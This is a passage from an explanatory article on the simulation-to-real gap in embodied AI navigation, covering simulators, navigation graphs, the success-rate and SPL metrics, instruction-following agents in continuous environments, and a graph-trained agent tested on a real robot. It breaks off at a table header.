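# The simulation-to-real gap in embodied AI: navigation graphs, synthetic images and approximate physics

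## Simulated worlds, the tasks set in them and how success is scored

Embodied AI is the study of agents that perceive and act through a body, such as a wheeled robot that finds its way around a house or an arm that picks up objects. Researchers train many of these agents in simulators, which are programs that draw an artificial world, move an artificial robot through it and compute what its sensors would register. An agent that does well in a simulator often does worse on a physical robot. This drop is called the simulation-to-real gap. It arises because every simulator simplifies something, such as the robot's movement, its camera images or the forces from objects it touches. Indoor navigation is a good place to study the gap because the tasks are easy to state and some groups have run the same agents in simulators and on robots.

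### Why robots learn in simulators

*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a widely used navigation simulator of the same name, gives several reasons not to train robots only in the real world. Real-world training can't run faster than real time, and a badly trained robot can damage itself or hurt someone. Robots and buildings are expensive, rare situations are hard to stage, and other laboratories can't easily recreate the same conditions. The cost of real-world data also falls little with scale, because every hour of it requires hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*.

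Simulators run much faster than real time. Habitat can render more than 10,000 small images a second on a single graphics processor, while AI2-THOR, an earlier simulator of household rooms, rendered tens. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) used this speed to train one navigation agent for 2.5 billion steps. At one second per step, that is about 80 years of experience, and 64 graphics processors completed the training in 2.75 days.

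Simulation also saves time in testing. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran nine navigation policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles. The 405 robot runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in all, and safety rules required a person to watch. The same comparison in simulation took under a minute.

### One simulated step and the training loop

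A simulated episode is a loop. It needs a scene, meaning the shapes and surfaces of a building held in computer memory, and a state, which for a navigating robot can be as little as a position and a heading. From that state the simulator renders an observation, usually a colour image and often a depth image as well, which records the distance to each visible surface. The policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next, then outputs an action. The simulator updates the state to reflect that action, and the loop starts again. In symbols:

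o(t) = O(s(t)), then a(t) = π(o(1), …, o(t), goal), then s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, π the policy, O the rendering and T the state update. On a physical robot, a camera replaces O and the laws of physics replace T, while π can stay the same. Kadian and colleagues built software that lets users move an agent from the Habitat simulator to a LoCoBot robot by changing one line of code.

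The original Habitat experiments use a simple simulation. The robot is an upright cylinder, 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall, with a forward-facing camera. It has four actions: turn left exactly 10 degrees, turn right exactly 10 degrees, move forward 0.25 m, and stop. An idealised GPS and compass give the robot its exact position and heading after every step, information no indoor robot has. An episode ends when the robot takes the stop action or has used 500 actions.

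In reinforcement learning, the training software repeatedly runs the policy for a while, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Savva and colleagues rewarded each step by the number of metres it took off the agent's remaining route, minus a time penalty of 0.01, and added 10 when the agent reached the goal. Wijmans and colleagues ran many copies of the agent at once in different buildings and pooled the adjustments. Agents that follow written instructions often learn by imitation instead, with the software comparing the policy's choice at each step to the next move on a known correct route.

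Training in a simulator rewards whatever works under the simulator's own observation function O and transition function T. If T lets a simulated robot do something that a real one cannot, and this shortens the route, training will tend to reinforce it.

### Scanned buildings, built rooms and physics engines

Much navigation research uses scans of real buildings. Matterport3D contains 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings, taken on average 2.25 m apart, and 3D surface models that software assembled from the same images. Gibson is larger, with 572 scanned spaces, but their quality is uneven. Savva and colleagues inspected the Gibson scans for holes, floating surfaces and poor textures, and kept 106.

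Scans preserve the variety of real interiors. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, argue that almost every coffee mug, pot plant and wallpaper in real photographs is unique, which is hard to match with a limited library of digital models. They also note that most of the Matterport3D homes are very tidy and often luxurious, that the scans contain very few people or animals, and that the camera tends to be placed where the view is good, which is not necessarily where a robot would be. Scans are also static, so the furniture stays where it was when the home was scanned.

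The name Matterport3D refers both to a set of building scans and to a simulator that Anderson and colleagues built on them. Their simulator shows the original panoramas, and the agent jumps between the spots where the camera stood, along a fixed network called a navigation graph. Habitat, another simulator, loads the surface models of the same buildings and lets the agent move anywhere on the floor. Agents trained in the same 61 houses can therefore learn quite different things about movement, depending on the simulator.

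AI2-THOR uses synthetic rooms assembled from digital models rather than scans. Its first version had 120 rooms, divided among kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. An agent can move objects or change their state, which a plain scan does not allow. However, the images look less like photographs, and each scene in the first version was a single room, so agents could not navigate between rooms. Software can also generate such scenes by rule, which yields more of them from the same set of objects.

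Physics engines compute how bodies move under forces, and researchers use them when a robot has to walk, grasp or push. MuJoCo is one such engine. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim is what *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) calls a platform, which combines a physics engine with scene building, image rendering, sensors and robot models. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual simplifications. Engines treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They reduce contact between surfaces to a few points with a simplified friction rule, and most assume that motors deliver the commanded torque (turning force) at once. They also compute motion in small time steps, and smaller steps are more accurate but take more computing.

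A platform can combine these approaches by loading scanned buildings into a physics engine. Later versions of Habitat, for example, include the Bullet engine for collisions and moving objects. Speed is usually the limiting factor. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (2021) reports up to 3,000 images a second for one copy of Habitat and about 100 for iGibson, a simulator in which the robot can push objects around. This difference matters to researchers who need billions of steps.

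### Three navigation tasks

In point-goal navigation, an agent without a map must reach a position given as a distance and a direction, for example 5 m north and 10 m east of where it started. In object-goal navigation, it must find a kind of object, such as a refrigerator, in a building it has not visited, so it needs some idea of what refrigerators look like and which rooms contain them. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) defined both tasks on behalf of a working group in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, after researchers had spent two years setting them up in incompatible ways.

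Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) gives the agent a written route instead of goal coordinates. In one instruction from Room-to-Room, the first large VLN dataset, the agent must go upstairs past a piano, turn right at the end of the hallway and wait beside moose antlers on the wall. The dataset has 21,567 instructions, which average 29 words and describe routes averaging 10 m. People who tried the task by clicking through the images reached the goal 86.4% of the time.

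In all three tasks the agent must declare that it has finished. The working group insisted on this because an agent that passes the goal without stopping has not shown that it recognised the place. The group also wanted distance to the goal measured along the shortest walkable route, since a robot on the wrong side of a wall may be half a metre from its target in a straight line but have to travel much farther to reach it.

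### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a set distance of the goal. Habitat's point-goal task allows 0.2 m, whereas Room-to-Room allows 3 m, roughly one jump on its navigation graph. Success rates on the two tasks therefore cannot be compared.

A robot that stops within 3 m of the goal can also be in the wrong room. For example, a robot told to stop once it is out of the door can stop just inside it and still pass the distance test. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two VLN systems on a wheeled robot and scored each run twice, once by distance alone and once by whether the robot had also stopped where the instruction asked. The better system's success rate was 51% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

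Success rate also ignores the route, so an agent that searches every room before arriving scores the same as one that walks straight there. SPL, short for success weighted by path length, corrects for this. For N episodes:

SPL = (1/N) × the sum over episodes of S × l / max(p, l)

In success weighted by path length (SPL), S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent succeeds after travelling 12.5 m, the episode scores S × l / p = 1 × 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. If the agent stops in the wrong place, the episode scores 0, however efficient its path. Averaged over these two episodes, the SPL is 0.4 and the success rate is 50%.

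The max in the denominator caps each episode's score at 1, even if the recorded path is shorter than the supposed shortest one. This can happen when a simulator lets an agent slide along a wall after a collision and records the shortcut as a straight line.

SPL combines success and path length in one number, so different behaviour can produce the same score. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds half the time, by perfect routes, and another that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. Both score 0.5. SPL also does not measure time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that pausing or turning on the spot does not lower the score, and that tight turns around obstacles score higher even where a robot would arrive sooner on a longer, smoother curve.

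In 2018 the working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to count as good in an unfamiliar and reasonably complex building. A year later Wijmans and colleagues had an agent that failed about one validation episode in a thousand and came within 3% of the shortest-path score. The agent always knew its exact position, and every action in the simulator worked exactly as specified. The result shows what a policy can learn under those conditions, but not how well it would work on a robot.

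### The gap and where it enters

Wong and colleagues define the simulation-to-real gap for a single policy as its score in simulation minus its score on the robot. If a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated episodes and 55% of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute difference instead and call it the performance gap, keeping "reality gap" for the mismatch between simulation and reality. The distinction is useful because a large mismatch need not cause a large drop in score if the policy does not depend on the features that differ.

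Keeping the gap's sign is also useful, since the gap is negative when a policy scores higher in reality than in simulation. Kadian and colleagues scanned their laboratory room to make a digital replica and ran the same trips in both. Under the simulator settings of a 2019 public competition, a policy that steered by colour images had an SPL of 0.69 in the replica and 0.44 in the room, while one that estimated depth from its images had 0.37 in the replica and 0.53 in the room.

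A mismatch can enter at four places, one of which is the action. A command to move forward 0.25 m moves the simulated robot exactly that far, but real wheels slip and motors lag, so the same sequence of commands can end in quite different spots.

A simulator also needs a rule for updating the state after each action. It may jump the agent to the next viewpoint, let it slide along a wall, or move it without computing forces.

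Images and other sensor readings also differ between simulation and reality. Wang and colleagues saw more motion blur and lens flare in their robot's camera images than in Habitat's. When Kadian and colleagues estimated LoCoBot's position from its wheels and motion sensors, the error averaged about 40 cm, twice the 20 cm that counts as success in the task. They had to add a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 cm.

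The last is the range of scenes. Even with perfect images and physics, a simulator would prepare a policy only for the kinds of places it contains, and a few dozen tidy homes do not include libraries, cafés or crowded corridors.

### Three drops that are easy to confuse

Papers report several kinds of fall in performance, and only one of them is the simulation-to-real gap.

A policy may do worse in unseen buildings, those outside its training set, than in seen ones. The first neural agent that Anderson and colleagues trained on Room-to-Room succeeded on 38.6% of new instructions in seen buildings and 21.8% in unseen ones. The simulator, camera and manner of movement were the same in both cases, so the agent had evidently learned a good deal that was specific to the buildings it trained in.

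Changing the set of scenes can distort this comparison. Savva and colleagues trained an agent with colour and depth images on Gibson, and its SPL fell from 0.70 on new Gibson buildings to 0.53 on Matterport3D. Much of the fall probably reflects a harder test, because Matterport3D buildings are larger and the routes longer. Even an agent trained on Matterport3D scored only 0.42 there.

A policy may also lose performance when it moves from one simulator to another. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* describes training in Habitat, for speed, and testing in iGibson. The two simulators differ in rendering and physics, so such a test can expose a policy that depends on the quirks of one of them. The test is easy to run before trials on a real robot, but it can't reveal problems caused by any simplification that both simulators share.

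Strictly, the simulation-to-real gap is the drop in performance from simulator to robot. Measuring it cleanly requires keeping the building and the task the same, as a digital replica does, but many published comparisons change them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the weaker VLN system succeeded in 61% of simulated episodes and 22% of robot episodes, a gap of 39 points. The stronger one succeeded in 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. However, the robot was tested in ten other places, including an outdoor garden, and 30% of its instructions were of harder types, such as vague requests or orders to turn back. The results are good evidence that the systems do worse in practice, but they do not separate the loss caused by the simulator from the loss caused by new places and harder instructions.

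### Predictivity

Predictivity is how well the differences between policies in simulation match the differences between them on robots. A simulator that overrates every policy by 20 points therefore has a large gap but perfect predictivity. Researchers often express predictivity as a correlation, which is close to 1 when policies with higher simulated scores also have proportionally higher scores on the robot, and close to 0 when simulated scores barely predict real ones.

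## Navigation graphs that replace movement with jumps between viewpoints

Most early VLN research used the Matterport3D simulator, where agents jump between camera positions, so the first published success rates come from agents that could not bump into a table or lose track of where they were. Researchers can measure part of the effect of this simplification without a robot by giving agents the same instructions in a simulator that allows free movement.

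### How the simulator turns a building into a graph

Anderson and colleagues built their simulator from photographs because the 3D surface models of the same buildings have gaps, particularly at windows and mirrors. As a result, an agent can look around only from places where photographs were taken. Each viewpoint has 18 images taken from a single point at about standing height, which together cover everything except the areas directly above and below. The agent can turn and tilt its camera, but it can't take half a step to see round a corner.

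The team made a graph for each building to define which jumps are allowed. Its nodes are the viewpoints, and an edge joins two of them if a robot should be able to move between them. Software traced rays through the surface model to find obstacles between viewpoints, then removed every edge longer than 5 m. People then checked each graph by hand for obstacles missing from the model. On average, a graph has 117 viewpoints and a viewpoint has 4.1 neighbours.

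At each step t the simulator computes the places that the agent may occupy next:

W(t+1) = {v(t)} ∪ {v : an edge joins v(t) and v, and v lies within P(t)}

Here v(t) is the current viewpoint and P(t) is the region between the left and right edges of the camera view. The agent can stay where it is or jump to any neighbour it is facing, and the jump always works. In most work after 2018, the agent receives the whole panorama at once and chooses directly from the list of neighbours.

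The routes in the Room-to-Room dataset come from the same graphs. Anderson and colleagues picked pairs of viewpoints, mostly in different rooms, and took the shortest path between them. They kept paths of at least 5 m with four to six edges, which left 7,189 routes, and paid workers to write three instructions for each. Every route therefore starts and ends on a viewpoint and needs about the same number of jumps, and an agent can benefit from both patterns without understanding the instructions.

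### Known topology, oracle navigation and perfect localisation

Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond the Nav-Graph* that the graph introduces three assumptions that a robot cannot rely on: known topology, oracle navigation and perfect localisation.

Known topology means that the agent always has a correct list of the places it can go next, even in a building it has never visited. In many systems, the agent picks a direction in the panorama and the simulator moves it to the connected viewpoint closest to that direction. A robot in an unfamiliar house has no such list, so it has to work out from its sensors whether the gap beside the sofa leads anywhere.

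Oracle navigation assumes that something other than the agent handles movement between viewpoints and never makes a mistake. An edge can be several metres long and lead around small obstacles, because the people who checked the graphs allowed for that. The agent also goes straight from one panorama to the next, whereas a moving robot receives a long stream of images, many of them badly framed.

Perfect localisation means the agent always has its exact position and heading. Many graph agents use this information directly, for example by encoding a move as 30 degrees to the west and 1.12 m forward, and others build maps from it. An indoor robot has to estimate its position, and the estimate can be far off, as LoCoBot's was.

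With all three assumptions in place, Krantz and colleagues argue, little is left of the task except "visually-guided graph search".

### Moving the routes into continuous space

Krantz and colleagues made VLN-CE (VLN in continuous environments) to remove the assumptions built into navigation graphs. It uses the Room-to-Room instructions in the Habitat simulator. The agent takes the same small steps as in the original Habitat experiments, but each turn is 15 degrees instead of 10. It has one forward-facing camera that records colour and depth, and it is not told its position or heading.

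The simplest way to place the old viewpoints in the new space is to move each one to the nearest point on the surface model. This failed for 73% of viewpoints, because the nearest point was more than 0.5 m away or was somewhere the agent could not stand. Much of that failure comes from the height of the camera, since the nearest surface to a camera on a tripod is often a table top or a ceiling. The team then searched up to 2 m down from each viewpoint and took the standing place with the smallest sideways shift. After manual corrections, 98.3% of viewpoints had a counterpart, and only 3% had moved sideways, by 0.19 m on average. The 73% failure rate is therefore weak evidence against the graph, since it comes from a crude method.

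The routes are a better test. A path-search program looked for a way through the surface model between each pair of consecutive viewpoints, and a route passed if an agent following these paths could always get within 0.5 m of the next viewpoint. 77% of the routes passed. About a fifth of the failures included a viewpoint with no counterpart in the model. In the others, two consecutive viewpoints were in disconnected parts of the model.

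Some of these breaks are faults of the surface model, such as holes where the real floor is walkable. Others come from chairs and doors that moved between photographs. The people who checked the graph joined two viewpoints if there appeared to be a way through, even where most of the other photographs showed a closed door. A robot that arrived while the door was shut could not follow that edge.

The converted routes also require many more decisions, averaging 55.88 actions compared with four to six jumps on the graph. As a rough illustration, an agent that made each decision correctly 90% of the time and could not recover from a mistake would finish a five-jump route 59% of the time and a 56-action route 0.3% of the time. To finish the longer route 59% of the time, it would need to make 99.1% of its decisions correctly. Real agents do better than this because they can easily undo an extra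 turn, but a longer route still gives them more chances to drift from the instruction.

### Evidence that the graph raised the scores

Anderson and colleagues tested an agent that ignores both its camera and its instruction. It turns to a random heading and makes five forward jumps, turning right whenever there is no viewpoint ahead. In unseen validation buildings, it succeeded in 16.3% of episodes. Krantz and colleagues tested a similar agent in VLN-CE, which picks a random heading, takes 37 forward steps and stops. It succeeded in about 3% of episodes.

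Krantz and colleagues caution that the two figures are "not directly comparable" because the agents follow different rules, but the distances travelled help to explain the difference. With nothing in the way, 37 steps of 0.25 m would cover 9.25 m, but the VLN-CE agent covered only 3.71 m on average because it ran into things and got stuck. The graph agent, which can't get stuck, covered 9.77 m in five jumps. That distance is close to the length of a typical route, and every route requires four to six jumps.

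Some regularities in the routes remain in continuous space. A trained VLN-CE agent that received no instruction still succeeded in 17% of unseen episodes, compared with 20% for the same simple design with the instruction. This agent had to learn to get around a building before it could exploit the typical shape of a route, whereas random jumps were enough on the graph.

The best agent Krantz and colleagues trained succeeded in 32% of unseen VLN-CE episodes, with an SPL of 0.30. To compare it with graph agents, they converted its continuous paths into sequences of viewpoints by repeatedly snapping to the nearest connected one, then submitted these sequences to the Room-to-Room leaderboard. It scored 0.21 SPL on the test buildings, while the best graph agent in the comparison scored 0.47 and one with a similar network design scored 0.38.

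This comparison is unfair to the continuous agent, as the VLN-CE paper notes. About 20% of the Room-to-Room routes are not navigable in VLN-CE, so the agent could not succeed on them. Converting a smooth path to the graph can also turn it into a zigzag where there are few viewpoints. On the validation buildings, the two effects together cost about 10 points of SPL (0.30 in VLN-CE against 0.20 after conversion). Adding 10 points to the test score gives roughly 0.31, still well short of 0.47. The camera accounts for some of the remaining difference, since most graph agents of the time saw a full panorama and the VLN-CE agent saw 90 degrees. The graph probably explains a good part of the gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

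Results on the graph also did not reliably predict which training methods would work in continuous environments. Graph agents had improved with two popular additions to training, a signal for how far along the route the agent is and extra routes with machine-written instructions. In VLN-CE, each addition used alone lowered SPL by 0.01 to 0.03. The best agent combined both with DAgger, which also trains the agent on situations its own mistakes have led to, labelled with the correct next action.

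### Is a graph a reasonable interface?

Anderson and colleagues had anticipated the criticism. They argued that jumps are not a serious limitation for most high-level tasks, because even a real robot may not need to replan with every new image. They added that agents in simulators with continuous movement usually had a small, fixed set of actions anyway.

Krantz and colleagues themselves give a fuller version of this defence. Mapping systems can locate a robot well in suitable conditions, and path planners can drive it a few metres around obstacles. The agent that reads the instruction then only has to choose a waypoint, a nearby position that a separate controller drives the robot to, and the graph is a fair stand-in for that choice. They object that each of these components sometimes fails. An agent trained on the graph never chooses a waypoint that turns out to be unreachable, so it has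 no chance to learn what its controller cannot do.

Krantz and Lee (2022), in *Sim-2-Sim Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, measured the disagreement by moving a graph agent into VLN-CE. They used a recurrent version of VLN-BERT, one of the strongest graph agents of the time, and added two components. One takes a panorama and a laser scan and proposes five nearby positions, which the agent treats as neighbours on its graph. The other builds a small map from depth images, plans a path to the chosen position and issues the steps and turns. An earlier team had used a similar arrangement to run a graph agent on a physical robot.

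The transferred agent succeeded in 44% of episodes on the VLN-CE test set, where the best published agent trained entirely in continuous space had managed 32%. It needed 12 hours of further training on one graphics processor, compared with more than 7,000 for the earlier agent. The experiment's main value for the argument over graphs is that Krantz and Lee replaced the graph's conveniences one at a time. These are the success rates in unseen validation buildings:

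| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original graph, photographs | 61% |
| Original graph, rendered images, agent retrained on them | 60% |
| Free movement between graph viewpoints along exact paths | 60% |
| Free movement between graph viewpoints, paths planned from depth images | 55% |
| Graph viewpoints rounded to the grid that the proposal component uses | 49% |
| Learned proposals in place of graph viewpoints, after further training | 43% |

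Krantz and Lee attribute 1 point of the loss to the smaller set of routes, 1 to the images, 5 to the driving and 12 to the choice of candidate positions. (These add up to slightly more than the total because the two one-point losses overlap.) The driving result supports the defenders of the graph. The agent did as well when it followed paths exactly as when it jumped, although it stopped 0.08 m from its target on average. With the realistic planner it stopped 0.40 m away on average, mainly because of a minority of bad failures, but it lost only 5 points.

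The candidate viewpoints are a bigger problem for the defence. The graph gives an agent a list of sensible places to go, and losing that list hurt performance more than twice as much as losing perfect movement between viewpoints. Stairs account for half of the loss. The transferred agent succeeded in 19% of episodes with a height change of more than 1 m, against 48% of the others, because the component that proposes places to go relied heavily on a flat laser scan and often missed the staircase. On the original graph, success was higher on routes with a large height change, at 68% against 57% on the rest. Krantz and Lee suspect this is because viewpoints on stairs have few neighbours, which leaves the agent fewer ways to go wrong.

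Localisation has no entry in the breakdown, so the cost of an agent not knowing exactly where it is remains unmeasured there.

### Waypoint predictors and graphs built on the way

If most of the loss comes from the candidates, the obvious remedy is to predict them better. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a waypoint predictor that several later systems have reused. It estimates from the agent's surroundings how likely each nearby position is to be a good waypoint, then keeps a few separate peaks. Agents designed for the graph can choose among these peaks as they used to choose among viewpoints. The predictor is trained on the Matterport3D graphs, whose edges people checked by hand in 2017, and learns to predict where the edges would be in a new building.

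Such an agent sees only the waypoints around it. If it realises three moves later that it took the wrong door, it has to find its way back through a series of separate choices. An, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ETPNav*, dealt with this by having the agent build its own graph during the episode. At each stop the predictor proposes waypoints, and the software compares them with the places already on the graph:

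- If a waypoint lies close to a place the agent has visited, the software adds an edge to that place and discards the waypoint.
- If it lies close to a place the agent has seen but not visited, which ETPNav calls a ghost node, the software averages the two.
- Otherwise the waypoint becomes a new ghost node.

A planning network then takes the instruction, scores every ghost node on the graph along with the option to stop, and picks the highest-scoring option. If the chosen node is far away, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route. The controller turns the agent towards each place on the route and moves it forward. When a forward step fails to change the agent's position, the controller tries up to seven other headings until one works. The software also deletes a ghost node before the agent sets off for it, so the agent can't keep choosing a place it cannot reach.

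An and colleagues found that the predictor worked better from depth images alone than from depth and colour together, probably because a waypoint only describes where there is room to go. They had reached the same conclusion with their winning entry in a 2022 contest on longer routes, described in *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition* (2022).

ETPNav succeeded in 57% of unseen validation episodes and 55% of test episodes, compared with 43% and 44% for Krantz and Lee. At test time it drops two of the three assumptions, since it receives no list of neighbours and has to control its own movement, but it keeps perfect localisation. The simulator supplies the agent's exact position throughout, and both the graph and the check for a blocked step depend on it. An and colleagues suggest that estimates of movement from camera images could replace the exact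 position, but they did not test this. The planning network also trains on the original Matterport3D graphs before it trains in continuous space.

Later systems kept this design and raised the scores. In *LCGNav*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report 65.3% success for ETP-R1, a successor of ETPNav that adds routes generated with language models and a final stage of reinforcement learning. LCGNav turns the depth view of each current candidate into a small 3D point cloud and discards points more than 3 m away. This left success almost unchanged at 65.1% but raised SPL from 55.8 to 56.9 out of 100. The eight-point rise in success since ETPNav therefore comes mostly from better training, with much the same interface.

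*P3Nav* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained waypoint prediction as part of the same network that recognises objects and chooses the route. The agent reached 62% success and 52 SPL. Using an external waypoint predictor instead lowered the success rate by only 0.3 points, which suggests that waypoint prediction is no longer the main obstacle for this kind of agent.

### Low-level agents catch up

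In 2022, agents that output steps and turns directly had to learn language, vision and steering together over long episodes, and they trailed far behind agents that used waypoints. That changed as researchers began to build the direct agents on large vision-language models, which are pre-trained to connect words with images. Such a model receives the instruction, the current camera image and some earlier images, and writes a short movement command such as "turn right 15 degrees". Software translates the command into simulator actions, the agent carries them out, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

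Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PoseVLN*, report the best result of this kind found in work up to November 2026. Their agent uses a single colour camera, with no depth images, panorama or position from the simulator. It outputs four actions at a time, along with an estimate of how far they will move and turn the camera. The agent adds up these estimates to track where it took each earlier image. It succeeds in 64.6% of unseen validation episodes, with an SPL of 59.4.

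The older results in this table are useful mainly as history. All figures are for unseen validation buildings in R2R-CE, the Room-to-Room version of VLN-CE.

| System | Agent chooses | Main sensors | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krantz and colleagues, 2020 | Steps and turns | One colour-and-depth camera | 32 | 30 |
| Krantz and Lee, 2022 | Waypoints | Panorama, depth, laser scan | 43 | 36 |
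| ETPNav, 2023 | Waypoints on its own graph | Panorama with depth, exact position | 57 | 49 |
| P3Nav, 2026 | Waypoints on its own graph | Panorama with depth | 62 | 52 |
| ETP-R1 as reported by Peng and colleagues, 2026 | Waypoints on its own graph | Panorama with depth, exact position | 65.3 | 55.8 |
| ETP-R1 with LCGNav, 2026 | Waypoints on its own graph | Panorama with depth, exact position | 65.1 | 56.9 |
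| PoseVLN, 2026 | Steps and turns | One colour camera | 64.6 | 59.4 |

The two approaches have about the same success rate. The 0.7-point difference between ETP-R1 and PoseVLN amounts to about 13 episodes out of 1,839, which is within sampling error. Hou and colleagues describe their agent as the best of those they compare, but their comparison leaves out ETP-R1. The low-level agent leads on SPL by at least 2.5 points. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes, which is about 92% for PoseVLN and 87% for the best waypoint agent. This is consistent with the waypoint agents' use of a graph of places seen earlier, which encourages an agent to go back and try another place.

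Low-level control also does better on the longer benchmark, RxR-CE. The benchmark is based on *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, built partly to counter known biases in earlier datasets. Its routes average about 15 m and need not be the shortest way to the goal. The simulated robot is wider than in R2R-CE and cannot slide along obstacles. PoseVLN succeeds in 62.0% of episodes and ETP-R1 with LCGNav in 59.8%. The comparison is loose, because Hou and colleagues tested only on the English instructions, while An and colleagues, whose design ETP-R1 follows, used all three languages.

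Low-level agents therefore have a narrow overall lead, with much simpler sensors. This matters for robots because a single colour camera is cheap, while an exact indoor position is not available. However, the simulator's exact steps make self-tracking easier than it would be on a robot, because PoseVLN can learn a nearly fixed relation between its commands and its movement. The body sway of a legged robot would weaken that relation. VLN-PE, a later benchmark with simulated robot physics, includes this sway.

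Small differences also need care because of how agents are now evaluated. The official server that scored them on hidden test routes closed in January 2026, and recent papers mostly report results on the unseen validation buildings. Researchers often use those same buildings to decide when to stop training, as both Krantz and colleagues and An and colleagues did, and this tends to make the results look a little better than they would on new buildings.

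### The interface still matters

The choice of output still matters with both approaches. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) describes AlphaNav, a small agent that outputs a bearing for its route. With the same trained weights, this output raised success on RxR-CE from 27.3% to 41.2% compared with another way of reading out the model's choice. That 13.9-point gain is larger than the gap between most of the competing systems in the table above. In the same tests, 99 of the 3,669 English episodes (2.7%) had goals that the agent could not reach in its version of the simulated buildings, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

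*MATCH* (2026) addresses the objection that a planner should learn what its controller cannot do. It first trains a planner and a low-level controller separately. In the last stage, they act together in the simulator, and each round of 128 episodes updates both. The planner can then learn from cases in which the controller fails to carry out its choice, which cannot occur on the original graph.

Many of the remaining failures have little to do with steering. *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 failed runs of NaVIDA, a recent vision-language agent that outputs steps and turns, and measured which part of the instruction the model attended to when it chose its next action. By the time the model was attending to the end of the instruction, it had covered on average only 18% of the distance to the goal in failed runs, compared with 80% in successful ones. In one case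 an ambiguous "tan couch" sent the agent the wrong way. It then took similar-looking rooms as evidence that it had completed later parts of the route, and it stopped indoors although the instruction told it to wait outside the house. Replacing the off-route images in the model's history with plain grey ones moved its attention back to an earlier part of the instruction in more than 91% of trials.

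Agents that move on a graph still succeed more often than agents in continuous space, though both have improved. In unseen validation buildings, the best graph agent in the 2020 comparison succeeded 47% of the time and the best VLN-CE agent 32%. In the 2022 transfer experiment, the figures were 61% and 43%. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 77% for a graph agent called VLN-AIEP, while the best agents in continuous space now reach about 65%. Both scores have risen by 30 points or more since 2020, and the gap between them has narrowed from 15 points to about 12.

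## Instruction-following agents trained on graphs and tested on robots

The most direct way to find out which difficulties a navigation graph leaves out is to train an agent on one and then run it on a robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) did this with one of the strongest graph agents of the time. It remains the most careful account of where such an agent loses performance, because it tested the agent on the same instructions in a real office and in a digital replica of that office.

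### The office, the replica and the robot

The office, which the team called Coda, is a 325 m² shared space with a lift lobby, long corridors, a lounge and several break-out areas. The agent never saw it in training. The team scanned it with a Matterport camera, left out six viewpoints that a wheeled robot could not reach, and joined the other 59 into a navigation graph. The scanned office then worked in the Matterport3D simulator like any other building.

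They then collected instructions as Room-to-Room had. Paid workers wrote four descriptions of each of 37 routes, other workers tried to follow them on screen, and the team discarded the description that led its follower furthest from the goal. The remaining 111 instructions cover 1,334 m of travel, and human followers succeeded on 93% of them. The agent, EnvDrop, succeeded 55.9% of the time in the replica and 49.9% in the standard unseen validation buildings, so Coda was not unusually hard for it.

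The robot was a TurtleBot2, a cheap wheeled base about 40 cm wide. It carried a consumer 360-degree camera 1.35 m above the floor, the same height as the scanner's tripod, along with a depth camera and a laser scanner near the ground. As in simulation, a run succeeded if the robot stopped within 3 m of the goal. Before the tests, the team ran the robot's software on the simulator's images and graph and got within 1% of the agent's original score, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the later drop in performance.

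### The subgoal model

A robot in an unfamiliar building has no navigation graph, so the team trained a "subgoal model" to propose nearby waypoints. The model uses image features from 12 headings at three camera angles, along with a laser scan laid out as a grid of headings and distances that marks which cells are occupied. For each grid cell, it estimates the probability that a waypoint lies there. The agent then scores up to five of the most confident proposals as if they were viewpoints on a navigation graph. A standard robot navigation package plans a path to the chosen waypoint and drives the robot there around obstacles.

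The Matterport3D graphs supplied the labels. The training penalty grew with the distance the predicted waypoints would have to move to match the true neighbours in the graph. The model therefore learned where camera operators tended to put their tripods, which is related to, but not the same as, where a robot can usefully go.

In Coda, 29% of the predicted waypoints fell within 0.5 m of a true neighbour on the graph, 60% within 1 m and 74% within 1.5 m. The 29% figure may be low partly because viewpoints in Coda were farther apart, averaging 2.8 m compared with 2.2 m in the training buildings. A waypoint 0.8 m from the nearest viewpoint may also be a good place to drive to. These explanations are less convincing for the 26% of waypoints that missed by more than 1.5 m.

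### The loss, step by step

The team changed the conditions in stages, starting from the replica and ending with a robot that knew nothing about the building.

| Condition | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
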